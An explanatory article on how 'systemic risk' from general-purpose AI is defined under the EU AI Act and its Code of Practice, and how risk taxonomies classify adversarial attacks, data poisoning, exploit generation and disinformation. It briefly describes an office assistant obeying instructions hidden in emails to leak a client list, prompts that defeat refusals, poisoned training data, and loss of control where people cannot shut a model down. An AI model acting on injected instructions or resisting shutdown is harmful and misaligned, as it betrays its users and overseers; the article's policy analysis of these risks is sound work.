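# Systemic risks from general-purpose AI: how they are classified, and how adversarial attacks, data poisoning, exploit generation and disinformation fit

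## What systemic risk from general-purpose AI means

Systemic risks from general-purpose AI are risks of large-scale harm to a society or an economy from AI models that can do many different tasks. The usual example of such a model is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies put the same model into search engines, office software, customer service and programming tools, so a flaw or dangerous ability in it can affect many people at once. Researchers and regulators have drawn up taxonomies of these risks that include tricking a model with crafted inputs, tampering with the data it learns from, and using it to break into computers or spread falsehoods.

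"Systemic risk" also has a legal meaning. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines the term more narrowly than ordinary usage does and puts extra duties on companies whose models pose such risk. Economists have used the term for much longer, in a different sense.

### General-purpose models

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. During pre-training, the provider (the company that develops the model and places it on the market) trains it on a very large amount of text. The model predicts the next fragment of text, called a token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. Engineers call this self-supervision because the correct answers come from the text itself and nobody has to label the data. The provider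 then fine-tunes the model on smaller, selected sets of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests.

The finished model takes a prompt and answers it token by token. The company running the product usually adds its own instructions to the user's question, and often documents or web pages, and the model reads all of it as one stream of text. A product can also connect the model to tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an email to send, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the prompt. By repeating this loop many times, the model can work through a long task as an "agent".

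Most firms that build products on a model reach it over the internet, through an interface that the provider controls. The weights stay on the provider's computers, where the provider can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. The provider of an open-weight model publishes the weights. Anyone can then run, copy and retrain the model, including to remove its refusals, and no one can recall the copies. A provider can use both arrangements for one family of models. The smallest version of the protein-design model ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download, while EvolutionaryScale keeps the 7-billion and 98-billion versions behind an interface with safety filters (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*).

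Article 3 of the EU AI Act requires a general-purpose model to show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and fit into a variety of other systems. Because these criteria are hard to check, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. However, a model that took 10^24 operations to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a smaller model with unusual breadth may be.

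### The Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk

Article 3 defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but it gives no formula for combining them. The simplest way is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of €10 billion in damage is equivalent to a certain loss of €10 million a year. Few people would treat those two situations alike, so it helps to report probability and severity alongside their product.

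The definition of systemic risk, in point 65 of the same article, has three elements.

One condition is that the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those the most advanced models have shown. The European Commission says it does not read this as a fixed level, so a model could in principle fall below the threshold without changing, if newer models overtook it.

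Another condition is that the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so a risk can qualify before any harm occurs. Read literally, damage to an election counts through its effect on the market. This seems odd, but it is probably because the EU passed the Act mainly under its powers over the internal market.

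The remaining element is that the risk "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the provider, through the firms that build products on the model, to the businesses and people who use them. If a model gives bad medical advice under certain conditions, every health product built on it may have the same fault.

Recitals are explanatory passages at the start of an EU law. *Recital 110*, also in the European Commission's edition, lists examples of systemic risk: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. According to the recital, systemic risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach.

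### The presumption at 10^25 operations

People can disagree about whether a model matches the most advanced ones, so the Act uses a proxy that a provider can calculate. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

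For the common kinds of language model, the Commission's guidelines give an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because each token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) on the way through the network, and about four more when the training program works backwards to compute the corrections. One worked example in the guidelines is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^25 threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach the threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

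According to the European Commission, the legal count goes beyond that formula to include computation used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, even samples the provider discards, but it excludes computation used to test the model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. The provider can know this before training starts, since companies plan their computing budgets in advance.

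The provider may contest the presumption, but it must show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. It cannot argue that safeguards have already dealt with the danger, because a model with good safeguards still belongs in the class. The safeguards count later, as part of the provider's duty to reduce the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, weighing matters such as the number of users, scalability and access to tools. An independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to candidates.

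Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, calls training computation a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks. Training computation is also easy to estimate early. But the number of models that reach the threshold is growing. In its 2024 Q&A, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission estimated that reaching the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and said that a handful of companies made such models. Epoch AI has counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

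With a hundred or more models above the threshold, most of them cannot be among the most advanced, so the threshold no longer identifies the models the definition describes. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated law of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists it as under review.

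The test can also miss a model that ought to worry regulators. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the protein-design model ESM3 could help someone develop a biological weapon, yet falls outside the class. Only a general-purpose model can be designated, and ESM3 probably isn't one under the Commission's guidelines, because it generates proteins and no human language. They say the small, downloadable version took about 10^24 operations to train. That figure probably belongs to a larger version, since training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on one pass through the 771 billion tokens they report would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. If so, the small version falls below even the 10^23 threshold, and the gap they describe is wider than they thought.

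### What bankers mean by the term

In finance, Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition of systemic risk is the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The legal scholar Schwarcz defines it as the risk that one event sets off a series of losses along a chain of institutions or markets. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) quotes both definitions and traces the idea through the bank runs of the 1930s and the 2008 financial crisis.

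Systemic risk arises from the links between institutions. For example, a bank fails and cannot repay a second bank. Depositors at a third bank take fright and withdraw their money, so that bank sells assets quickly, which lowers the value of the same assets elsewhere. This can happen even if none of the banks was unusually reckless, so an inspector who examined each one separately could pass them all.

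The AI Act instead starts with the properties of a single model. It covers linkage mainly through the value chain, where harm flows from one model to its many users. The two meanings therefore classify some cases differently. Suppose an advanced model helps a group carry out a devastating attack with a biological weapon. The Act's definition covers that risk even if no bank, power grid or government collapses. If hundreds of mediocre trading models reacted to bad news in the same way and crashed a market, a financial regulator would see a systemic event. The Act's definition fits this case badly because the cause is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, although Recital 110 does mention chain reactions. Hacker and colleagues consider the Act's definition too narrow for this sort of reason, while Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that it makes systemic risk a flexible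 but uncertain legal category.

Research on AI risk often defines systemic risk broadly. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) cites the EU AI Act's wording but reads it as covering large-scale threats to entire societies or economies. It also notes that finance uses "systemic risk" differently.

### From source to harm

A taxonomy can classify risks by source, event or harm. A source of risk is a factor that can give rise to harm, such as a capability, a weakness or a way of releasing a model. In an event, someone or something turns that factor into an incident. The harm is what people or institutions suffer. For example, an office assistant might obey instructions hidden in the emails it reads and have permission to send files. The weakness and the permission are sources. The event is an attacker's email that makes the assistant send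 out a client list, and the harm is the clients' loss of privacy. That harm becomes a candidate for systemic risk when thousands of companies run the same assistant.

Uuk and colleagues list 13 categories of systemic risk separately from 50 sources of that risk. The sources include the opacity of AI networks, the speed at which AI operates and unclear responsibility when something goes wrong. They observe that systemic risks rarely have a single source.

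Breaking a path to harm into steps shows where AI makes a difference. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing an agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. To take invented numbers, if each step has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole attempt has a 0.5^7 chance, or about 0.8%. If the chance rises to 80% for four of the steps, the total becomes 0.8^4 × 0.5^3, or about 5%, which is more than six times as high even though the other three steps are no easier. The conclusion about ESM3 rests on the researchers' own judgement of each step, which they call subjective, and they cite other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much to the real danger.

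The same chain helps to separate attacks on AI from attacks carried out with AI. An attack on AI exploits a weakness in the model, whereas an attack with AI uses the model as a tool, and the model may be working exactly as its maker built it. Recital 110 does not draw this distinction, but its wording supports it. The recital lists "model security" among the conditions that influence systemic risk, and lists offensive cyber capabilities and the facilitation of disinformation among the risks to watch.

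The four threats fall on different parts of the chain:

- Adversarial attacks exploit a weakness in a model already in use, by means of inputs crafted to make it behave as its operator does not intend.
- Data poisoning exploits a weakness in how models learn, by tampering with training data to change what a model picks up.
- Exploit generation is a harmful use, in which someone has a model produce working methods for breaking into software.
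- Disinformation is a harmful use, in which someone has a model produce false or misleading content in order to deceive.

Risks that are listed separately can contribute to the same harm. Suppose a criminal crafts a prompt that gets past a model's refusal to write an exploit, then uses the exploit to cut off a hospital's access to its patient records. Adding up the risks entry by entry would count this harm twice, once under adversarial attacks and once under exploit generation.

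The entries also call for different evidence and different defences. If testers find that a crafted prompt defeats a model nine times in ten, they still don't know how severe the failure is, because that depends on whether the model recommends films or approves payments. The severity of a harmful use is easier to picture, but it is hard to find out how much the model added to what the attacker could have done without it. Training the model to resist crafted prompts would have blocked this criminal's route to the exploit, but it would not stop a second criminal who downloads an open-weights model and removes its refusals.

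## How researchers build a taxonomy of AI risks

The categories in a taxonomy depend heavily on where its entries come from. Some researchers search academic papers for risks and group what they find. Others merge existing taxonomies, or start from a principle, such as who is to blame, and deduce the categories from it. The same incident can fall into quite different categories depending on the taxonomy.

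### Setting a purpose and knowing when to stop

A widely used method for building taxonomies comes from research on information systems. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, surveyed 73 papers that proposed a taxonomy and judged that 24 of them relied on intuition, with no explicit method. They wanted something more disciplined, and began with a definition. A taxonomy T is a set of dimensions D, and each dimension is a set of at least two characteristics C:

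T = {D₁, …, Dₙ}, where Dᵢ = {Cᵢ₁, …, Cᵢₖ} and k ≥ 2

Timing could be one dimension, with "before release" and "after release" as its characteristics. Other dimensions can have more characteristics. Every object must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension, so the characteristics within a dimension cannot overlap and must together cover every case. The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of characteristics in each dimension, so three dimensions with three characteristics each give 27.

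Before choosing any characteristics, the researcher decides who will use the taxonomy and what for. That purpose determines what Nickerson and colleagues call the meta-characteristic, a broad property from which all the characteristics must follow. In their example, computer buyers who care about processing power need a taxonomy that covers processors and memory, while those who care about everyday use need one that covers the user interface and how many programs can run at once. Similarly, a court assigning liability would want to sort AI risks by conduct, and a health ministry planning for emergencies would want to sort them by harm.

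The researcher then works in rounds. A round can start from cases, by examining a batch of objects and noting how they differ, or from ideas, by proposing dimensions and looking for objects that fit. Nickerson and colleagues tried this on mobile phone applications. They compared voice calls, messaging and mobile TV and found two dimensions: whether the user interacts in real time, and whether information flows one way or both ways. Because both dimensions were new, they had to do another round, with five more applications.

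The rounds end when the taxonomy meets eight objective conditions and five subjective ones. The objective conditions require, for example, that the last round added no dimension or characteristic and that every characteristic has at least one object under it. To meet the subjective conditions, the taxonomy should be concise, robust (able to tell objects apart), comprehensive, easy to extend, and explanatory. Conciseness and robustness can conflict. Nickerson and colleagues concede that even a taxonomy with all five qualities may be useless, and that the surest test is whether people use it.

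Researchers often use this method but skip parts of it. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, examined 160 papers that built a taxonomy. Of these, 123 used the 2013 method, but only 85 of the 160 stated a clear meta-characteristic and 77 stated their ending conditions.

### Collecting risks from academic papers

Uuk and colleagues built their taxonomy of systemic risks from a systematic review, in which researchers set their search terms and selection rules in advance and then apply them to every document. The team searched Web of Science, Scopus and the law database MyHein for academic work in English.

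In May 2024 the researchers tested two search strategies. Both required a term for AI and a term for large-scale harm, but the looser one accepted "systemic" and "risk" as separate words, while the stricter one required a phrase such as "systemic risk". Three reviewers judged samples of the results by title. They found 64 of 478 relevant under the loose strategy (13%) and 143 of 576 under the strict one (25%), so the researchers chose the strict one. The test measured how much irrelevant material each search returned, but not how many relevant papers it missed. For example, the strict search could have missed a paper that used only the phrase "risks to society".

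That search produced 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three reviewers independently read every title and abstract, settled their disagreements by discussion, and kept 112. On closer inspection they dropped another 26, most for not discussing risks, which left 86. The selection involved judgement, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the reviewers rejected a paper whose title refers to "failure modes" of machine learning, but kept one on the danger of finding alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

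The researchers then read the 86 documents quickly, noted the risks and sources of risk, and grouped them using the AI Act's definition and examples as a guide. Their 13 categories of risk are control (AI acting against human interests), democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Security includes cyber warfare and arms races, while warfare covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The separate list of 50 sources of risk is more varied, ranging from the ability to make pathogens deadlier to advertising-driven business models and people's habit of trusting a machine's answer.

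Uuk and colleagues call their taxonomy a first version based on a rapid review, and say that many of the documents had not been peer reviewed. They chose their keywords after only a brief, unstructured look at the literature. They planned to refine the categories over several rounds, citing the method of Nickerson and colleagues, but no revised version seems to have appeared. Most importantly, they recorded the literature's claims without judging their plausibility, so the paper on alien AI was included on the same terms as papers on financial stability. The 13 categories are therefore best read as a record of what academics were worried about by 2024.

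### Merging existing taxonomies

For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for taxonomies of AI risk and pooled the entries. The search returned 17,288 records, too many to read, so they used a program that learns from reviewers' choices and puts the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped when the last 50 records they screened contained nothing relevant and they had met their other coverage targets, which left 9,343 records unscreened.

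This shortcut nearly made the team miss an important paper. They had picked four key papers that any good search should find, and one was still several thousand places down the list when the other stopping conditions were met. A different ranking program put it in the top two. But the team already knew about that paper, so finding it gives only limited reassurance that the search caught the papers they didn't know about. Citation searches and expert suggestions offered another way to find those, and supplied 22 of the first 43 documents. Experts have since helped bring the total to 74.

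The team extracted 1,725 risks from these documents, keeping the original wording where possible. They sorted the risks by "best-fit framework synthesis", in which researchers classify risks with the existing framework that fits best, revise it where risks do not fit, and repeat until they do. The team did this twice, once for causes and once for hazards and harms. Their earlier paper, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), explains that a broad category such as "diffusion of responsibility" does not map onto a narrow one such as "noisy training data", so a single list could not hold both.

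The Causal Taxonomy has three dimensions:

- Entity: a human's decision or action causes the risk, or an AI system's does.
- Intent: the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, or an unexpected one.
- Timing: the risk occurs before the AI is deployed, or afterwards.

Each dimension also has an "other" option for risks that are unclear or that span several options. This makes the scheme complete in the sense that Nickerson and colleagues require, but it leaves about a fifth of the classified risks under "other" for entity and a quarter for timing. The source documents attribute 42% of all classified risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They place 62% after deployment and 13% before it.

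The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The domains are discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. Adversarial attacks and data poisoning belong in the subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems. Exploit generation belongs in the subdomain that covers cyberattacks and weapons, and disinformation belongs in the one that covers surveillance and influence at scale.

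When the database held 1,612 risks, these three subdomains contained 7%, 5% and 6% of them respectively. The repository does not record likelihood or severity, so these percentages show how often a subject appears in taxonomies, not how dangerous it is.

### Sorting by accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, did not collect risks at all. They borrowed from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure they want to avoid and divide its possible causes by one test after another. If the branches at every step cover all possibilities, so do the end points. Critch and Russell start from harm that AI technology has helped to cause on the scale of a society. Five questions then lead to six types:

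1. Is one identifiable group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted and briefly wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected". In one of the paper's fictional stories, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks.
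3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected". Here the story is of an email assistant that earns more approval when it makes its users nervous, and so gradually teaches people to distrust one another.
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference, as when a company keeps a profitable system running after its own staff have raised concerns.
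5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If they were, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

A set of categories can cover every case and still be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of dividing cases by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They based their own categories on accountability because it suggests where to look for new risks and what sort of policy might work. They also objected that an earlier taxonomy by Yampolskiy, which Slattery and colleagues later adapted to classify causes, presumes a single intention among an AI system's creators. Critch and Russell included Type 1 to cover cases where there is no single intention.

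However, the tree handles misuse awkwardly. Its fourth question is about the creators' intentions, yet one of the paper's examples of criminal weaponisation is a delivery-drone program that someone adapts to deliver explosives. The people who wrote the program meant no harm, so the case should fall under Type 4 or an earlier type, unless whoever adapts a program also counts as its creator. General-purpose models are usually misused this way, because criminals rarely train their own and can use one that a company built for other purposes.

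### Testing for overlap and gaps

A good taxonomy should not force its users to count one risk twice. In Uuk and colleagues' list, the categories of democracy, information and fundamental rights are hard to separate. Suppose fake accounts run by a language model give voters in one region the wrong polling date. The campaign spreads false information, distorts an election and keeps some citizens from voting, so it belongs in all three categories.

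The categories have different meanings. A flood of invented medical advice damages information without affecting an election, while a faulty face-recognition system that leads to thousands of wrongful arrests violates rights but has little effect on public information. The categories therefore work well as labels, but because one risk can carry several, they don't work as separate groups for counting risks. Turning each of the 13 categories into its own yes-or-no dimension would satisfy Nickerson and colleagues' definition, but it would create 2^13, or 8,192, cells. Nickerson and colleagues suggest five to nine dimensions as a rough guide to conciseness.

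Slattery and colleagues have the same difficulty with AI-generated disinformation, which fits both their misinformation domain and their domain for malicious actors. They admit that the domains overlap, and they put each risk only in the most relevant category to prevent double counting in the database. But a single reviewer classified each risk, and the team has not tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

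Neither of Uuk and colleagues' lists includes data poisoning by name. The closest entries among the sources of risk are incomplete or biased training data, which they describe as leading to discrimination, and limitations in adversarial robustness, which concern manipulated inputs. Neither entry covers deliberate tampering with training data. The search keywords are probably one reason for the gap, because computer scientists who study poisoning have little cause to write "systemic risk" or "existential harm". None of the 86 titles mentions poisoning. Slattery and colleagues also excluded documents about only one kind of risk, but the broad taxonomies they gathered cover security in enough detail for poisoning to fit naturally.

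On average, the frameworks in the repository cover 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 7% of them mention risks from interactions between AI systems. A newer taxonomy, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), focuses on these risks. Its categories include communication between systems, harmful coalitions, shared resources, and dependence on information or events early in a system's life.

### Mixed levels and shifting categories

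A list of risks becomes confusing when it mixes causes with effects. Uuk and colleagues separated risks from sources to avoid this, but some entries don't fit this division neatly. Their governance category describes AI as hard to govern, which could equally be a source, and "rapid development outpacing regulation" does appear among the sources. "Irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts more than what kind of harm it is. The repository's domains also mix causes with effects, listing "competitive dynamics", a cause, alongside "environmental harm", an effect.

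How a taxonomy classifies adversarial attacks depends on this choice. Uuk and colleagues treat weak adversarial robustness as a source of risk, not as one of their 13 risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classifies "adversarial AI risk" as a form of misuse, alongside biological and cyber risk. The repository has a security subdomain for such attacks. All three placements are defensible, but a regulator who read only the 13 categories could miss the subject, and one who added up entries from all three works would be counting causes and effects together.

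Sources also differ on whether misuse can count as a systemic risk. Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, divide nine risks into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks, and put cybercrime and politically motivated disinformation under misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, but warns that the groups are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Under the AI Act, by contrast, misuse can be a systemic risk, and the EU's Code of Practice names cyber offence as one, as Hacker and colleagues note. A reader who looked only under "systemic risks" in the first two works would not find cyberattacks and might wrongly conclude that both works treat cyberattacks as minor.

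Categories also have to fit risks that are added later. The MIT AI Risk Repository began in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 documents, according to its *Repository Update* (2025), which announced the fourth and latest version in December 2025. The number of risks has more than doubled since the repository began. In December 2024, its *Repository Updates* (2024) listed seven domains and 23 subdomains, and the team has since added one subdomain and no domains.

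This stability is encouraging, but the method makes it likely, because people who start with a set of categories tend to find that new risks fit them. Slattery and colleagues themselves say that the starting framework acts as a "lens". However, the subdomain numbers vary. On the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* numbers fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks as 4.3, while the journal article reverses them, so citing a subdomain by name is safer.

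The evidence of use is modest. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that MIT researchers worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology to map more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. That is a substantial application, but because MIT's own researchers took part, regular use by people with no stake in the project would be stronger evidence.

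### One poisoned dataset, two classifications

Suppose an attacker plants insecure code in a public dataset that a provider uses to train a coding model. The provider releases the model without noticing. Thousands of companies then use it to write software that contains the flaw the attacker wanted, and criminals use the flaw to break in.

Under the repository's Causal Taxonomy, the attacker's tampering is human, intentional and pre-deployment. It fits best in the Domain Taxonomy's subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems, because that subdomain's definition includes both development tools and manipulation that leads to unsafe outputs.

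Critch and Russell's tree classifies the case differently, as Type 3 or Type 4. Type 1 is ruled out because the provider is an identifiable group accountable for the model, and Type 2 because the provider presumably expected a popular coding model to have a large impact. The case is Type 3, "worse than expected", if the provider did not foresee a substantial risk to society, and Type 4 if it did, since it still meant no harm.

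| | Causal Taxonomy (Slattery and colleagues) | TASRA (Critch and Russell) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | Whoever causes the risk: the attacker | The creators of the technology: the provider |
| Was the harm intended? | Yes | No |
| Does timing count? | Yes: before deployment | No |
| Result | Human, intentional, pre-deployment | Type 3, or Type 4 if the provider foresaw the risk |

So the same incident is intentional in one scheme and unintentional in the other, because they are based on different people's intentions. The first classification is more useful to a security team, because it directs attention to the training data and whoever tampered with it, while the second is more useful to a regulator deciding what to demand of providers.

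The second answer would be unfair to careful providers, though. A provider that studied the danger of poisoning, took every reasonable precaution and still fell victim to it would be classed as Type 4, under the heading of wilful indifference, while a provider that never considered the danger would be classed as the milder Type 3. Anyone using the tree to assign blame would also need to ask what the provider did with its knowledge.

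The repository's classification can also vary, because its coders classify each risk as the original document presents it. If a document described the same incident as "the model writes insecure code", a coder could reasonably choose AI, unintentional and post-deployment, and file it under lack of capability or robustness. Two descriptions of one chain of events would then look like two separate risks in the database. To prevent this, the person recording the incident should describe every step from the tampering to the break-ins, and say which step each label describes.

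## What the European Code of Practice lists and what critics would add

The European Union's official taxonomy of systemic risks is Appendix 1 of the safety chapter in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the Code for the European Commission between October 2024 and July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories gain some legal certainty because regulators will assume that a provider who follows the Code complies with the AI Act, as Georgetown University's CSET explains. The safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only models in the Act's systemic-risk class. Most of the argument about the taxonomy concerns the four risks that every signatory must assess, and whether discrimination and other harms to people's rights should be added to them.

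### The layers of Appendix 1

The appendix begins with five types of risk from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power, false content and sexual images made without the subject's consent. The types can overlap.

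The Code next lists the characteristics that make a risk systemic. Three are essential and repeat the Act's conditions: high-impact capabilities, an impact on the EU market, and spread along the value chain. Six others strengthen the case. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities, grow with its reach, take effect quickly, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people or events cause disproportionate harm. The Code doesn't weight these six or set a minimum number. An engineered pandemic would probably have all of them. Biased hiring advice has fewer, because its effects on careers grow with the number of employers who use the model and are hard to undo, but build up gradually. The criteria therefore fit sudden catastrophes somewhat better than gradual harms.

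The appendix then lists 37 possible sources of risk in three groups:

- Capabilities are what a model can do. The 14 entries include offensive cyber skills, persuasion, long-term planning and the use of tools.
- Propensities are what a model tends to do. The ten entries include discriminatory bias, inventing facts and colluding with other AI systems.
- Affordances and context are what a model's set-up and surroundings allow. The 13 entries include the number of users, the way the provider releases the model, and how easily an attacker can remove its guardrails.

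These groups help to explain why equally capable models can pose different risks. For example, two models may be equally good at finding software flaws, but only vetted customers can use one, while anyone can download the other. The speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* praised these lists as the best of their kind. However, while most entries on the list of capabilities describe something a model can do, the capability to cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" describes a harm, so a tester would not know what to measure.

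Finally, the appendix names four specified systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks come from enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the discovery of software flaws or the writing of exploits.
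- Harmful manipulation means enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

A signatory must include these four whatever its own view of them. For other risks, it lists candidates from the five types, examines their characteristics and sources, and decides which are systemic. Suppose a signatory's model sometimes repeats private addresses from its training data. The signatory would list privacy as a candidate, under fundamental rights, and note the number of users as a source of risk. But if older models leak addresses just as often, it could conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and decide not to classify it as systemic.

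### From six compulsory risks to four

The compulsory list was originally longer. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had six entries: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. The persuasion entry expressly included large-scale disinformation and misinformation. The drafters also asked readers what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, so they had listed the risks before settling the criteria.

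The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) supplied criteria a month later. Besides the Act's definition and features such as speed and irreversibility, the criteria included whether major international frameworks recognise the risk, whether a provider can meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone has already shown how to assess parts of it. This draft had five compulsory risks. Automated AI research became part of a broader entry on loss of human oversight, and the cyber entry now mentioned exploit generation. The manipulation entry no longer used the word "disinformation" and referred instead to election interference and coordinated manipulation campaigns.

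Discrimination stayed on the list, but still only if it was both large-scale and illegal. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, had objected to both qualifiers. CDT (2024) argued that "large-scale" could give discrimination against small minorities a lower priority, although protecting minorities is the main purpose of the right to non-discrimination. It considered "illegal" too narrow because it is not yet clear exactly how anti-discrimination law applies to these models.

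In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the drafters intended to simplify the text, cut the list to four. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, report that discrimination moved to an optional list, where it joined privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, the environment and democratic processes. The drafters' stated reason, as quoted in CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), was that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws deal with these risks better.

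The second draft's practical criteria cannot explain the change. The drafters had applied them in December and kept discrimination, so they evidently thought then that providers could assess it. International recognition of the risk had not weakened either. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for advanced AI, expressly mentions harmful bias, and that Recital 110 of the AI Act takes almost all of its wording from that code. They suspect pressure from industry. Their evidence is a remark by one workshop participant about reducing the demands on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The workshop's rules kept the speaker anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the remark carried. The three critics also had a stake in the outcome, since two belonged to the drafting group and the other had helped to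 write the Act.

The final version softened the change a little. Signatories must now consider all five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, as a starting point when they look for systemic risks beyond the specified four. Hacker and colleagues call this a compromise, but they doubt that providers or regulators will pay much attention to discrimination, false information or environmental damage when the Code so clearly emphasises the specified four. Rights now appear in the specified list only under harmful manipulation, as something that manipulative capabilities could undermine.

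### Whether other laws cover the missing risks

The drafters had a reasonable argument for leaving discrimination to other laws. Whether a model discriminates in recruitment, for example, depends partly on the instructions and data it gets from an employer's software. The AI Act already has rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and the software's maker knows more about how it is used than the model's provider does.

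CDT found gaps in each of the laws the drafters cited. A product built on a general-purpose model may not count as high-risk, in which case the Act's main protections do not apply. If it does count, its maker must address only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information, and may be unable to correct a bias in someone else's model. The EU's data protection law applies to models case by case. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies' platforms, requires no assessment of rights.

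CDT's objection about bias inside the model is the strongest of these. If the provider leaves the problem to its customers and they cannot fix it, nobody is responsible for fixing it. The third draft made this worse because it did not require a provider to tell its customers what it had done to detect bias in its training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, compares models to car engines and argues that it makes more sense to set safety standards for an engine than to certify each type of car that uses it. The comparison works for a bias that every product inherits from the model, but less well for one that arises only when an employer combines the model with its own records.

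The second draft recognised that a provider may sometimes be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it. This suggested a possible solution, which the drafters did not pursue. The provider could measure a model's bias and publish the results, and the maker of each product could decide how to respond.

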